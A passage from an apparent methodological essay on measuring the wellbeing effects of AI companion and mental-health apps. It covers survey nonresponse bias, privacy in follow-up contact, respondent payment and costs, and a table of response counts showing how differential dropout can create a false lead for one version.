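These methods demand the most from the people who least want to take part. Someone who ignored a prompt because she was depressed may feel pressured by a third request, or take it as a reminder of how badly things are going. A developer can limit this by asking one or two questions instead of a full questionnaire, capping the number of attempts and letting people refuse permanently with one click. These limits will lower the response rate, but the tradeoff is reasonable.

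Contacting people who have left can compromise their privacy, since a phone call about an AI companion or a depression app could reveal their use of it to whoever picks up. The fairest time to ask permission is when someone joins the list, and they should be able to choose how they are contacted. People who say no, or who later delete their accounts, should remain in the counts as unreachable, without contact details. Follow-up also requires a link between a person and their answers, which Anthropic deliberately removes from its thumbs ratings. An outside research group could hold that link and give the developer only totals.

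Payment may attract people who click through for the money or open several accounts. Dutz and colleagues found little sign of careless answers in Norway, where 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefits and 95% of answers about living with children matched the registers. Accuracy barely changed with the payment. But those are facts that people know, and no register records how someone feels. A developer could add a question whose answer it can check, such as whether the person used the assistant that week, and compare accuracy between paid and unpaid users. The offer also works as a test only if it doesn't change how people feel or how favorably they answer.

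Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A 7–10% chance of a $110 card costs about $8 to $11 per answer, so 700 answers for one version would cost less than $8,000 in prizes. Telephone interviews would add staff costs, but only for the subsample.

### What to publish beside the score

Readers can't judge a wellbeing score without knowing how many people it leaves out. Academic researchers often omit this too. Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey-based papers published in five leading economics journals between 2015 and August 2020 and found that nearly half did not discuss nonresponse bias.

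A developer should publish four counts for each version: how many people it enrolled, how many were still active, how many it asked and how many answered. It should also divide each count by people's scores at an earlier survey, including a row for those who had no earlier score. For versions A and B, with 60,000 users each and last month's scores from the earlier example, the counts would be:

| Version | Score a month ago | Enrolled | Still active | Asked | Answered |
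|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 4,200 |
| A | 6 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 60 |
| A | 5 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 600 |
| B | 7 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 3,900 |
| B | 6 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 600 |

At this size, B's false lead of 0.03 points would be statistically significant, but so would the differences in who answered. B received 300 fewer answers from people who had been doing well and none from those who had scored 6. The counts can't show that these people got worse, since they might have recovered and lost interest. But the developer can use the counts to choose which users to include in a follow-up before deciding that B is better.

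The developer should also say what triggered the prompts, whether it offered payment, and, for any follow-up, how many people it tried to reach and how many it reached. If a count is unavailable, for example because nobody logged how many users saw a pop-up, the developer should say so instead of leaving out the column. It may need to merge rows with very few people so that nobody can work out an individual's score.
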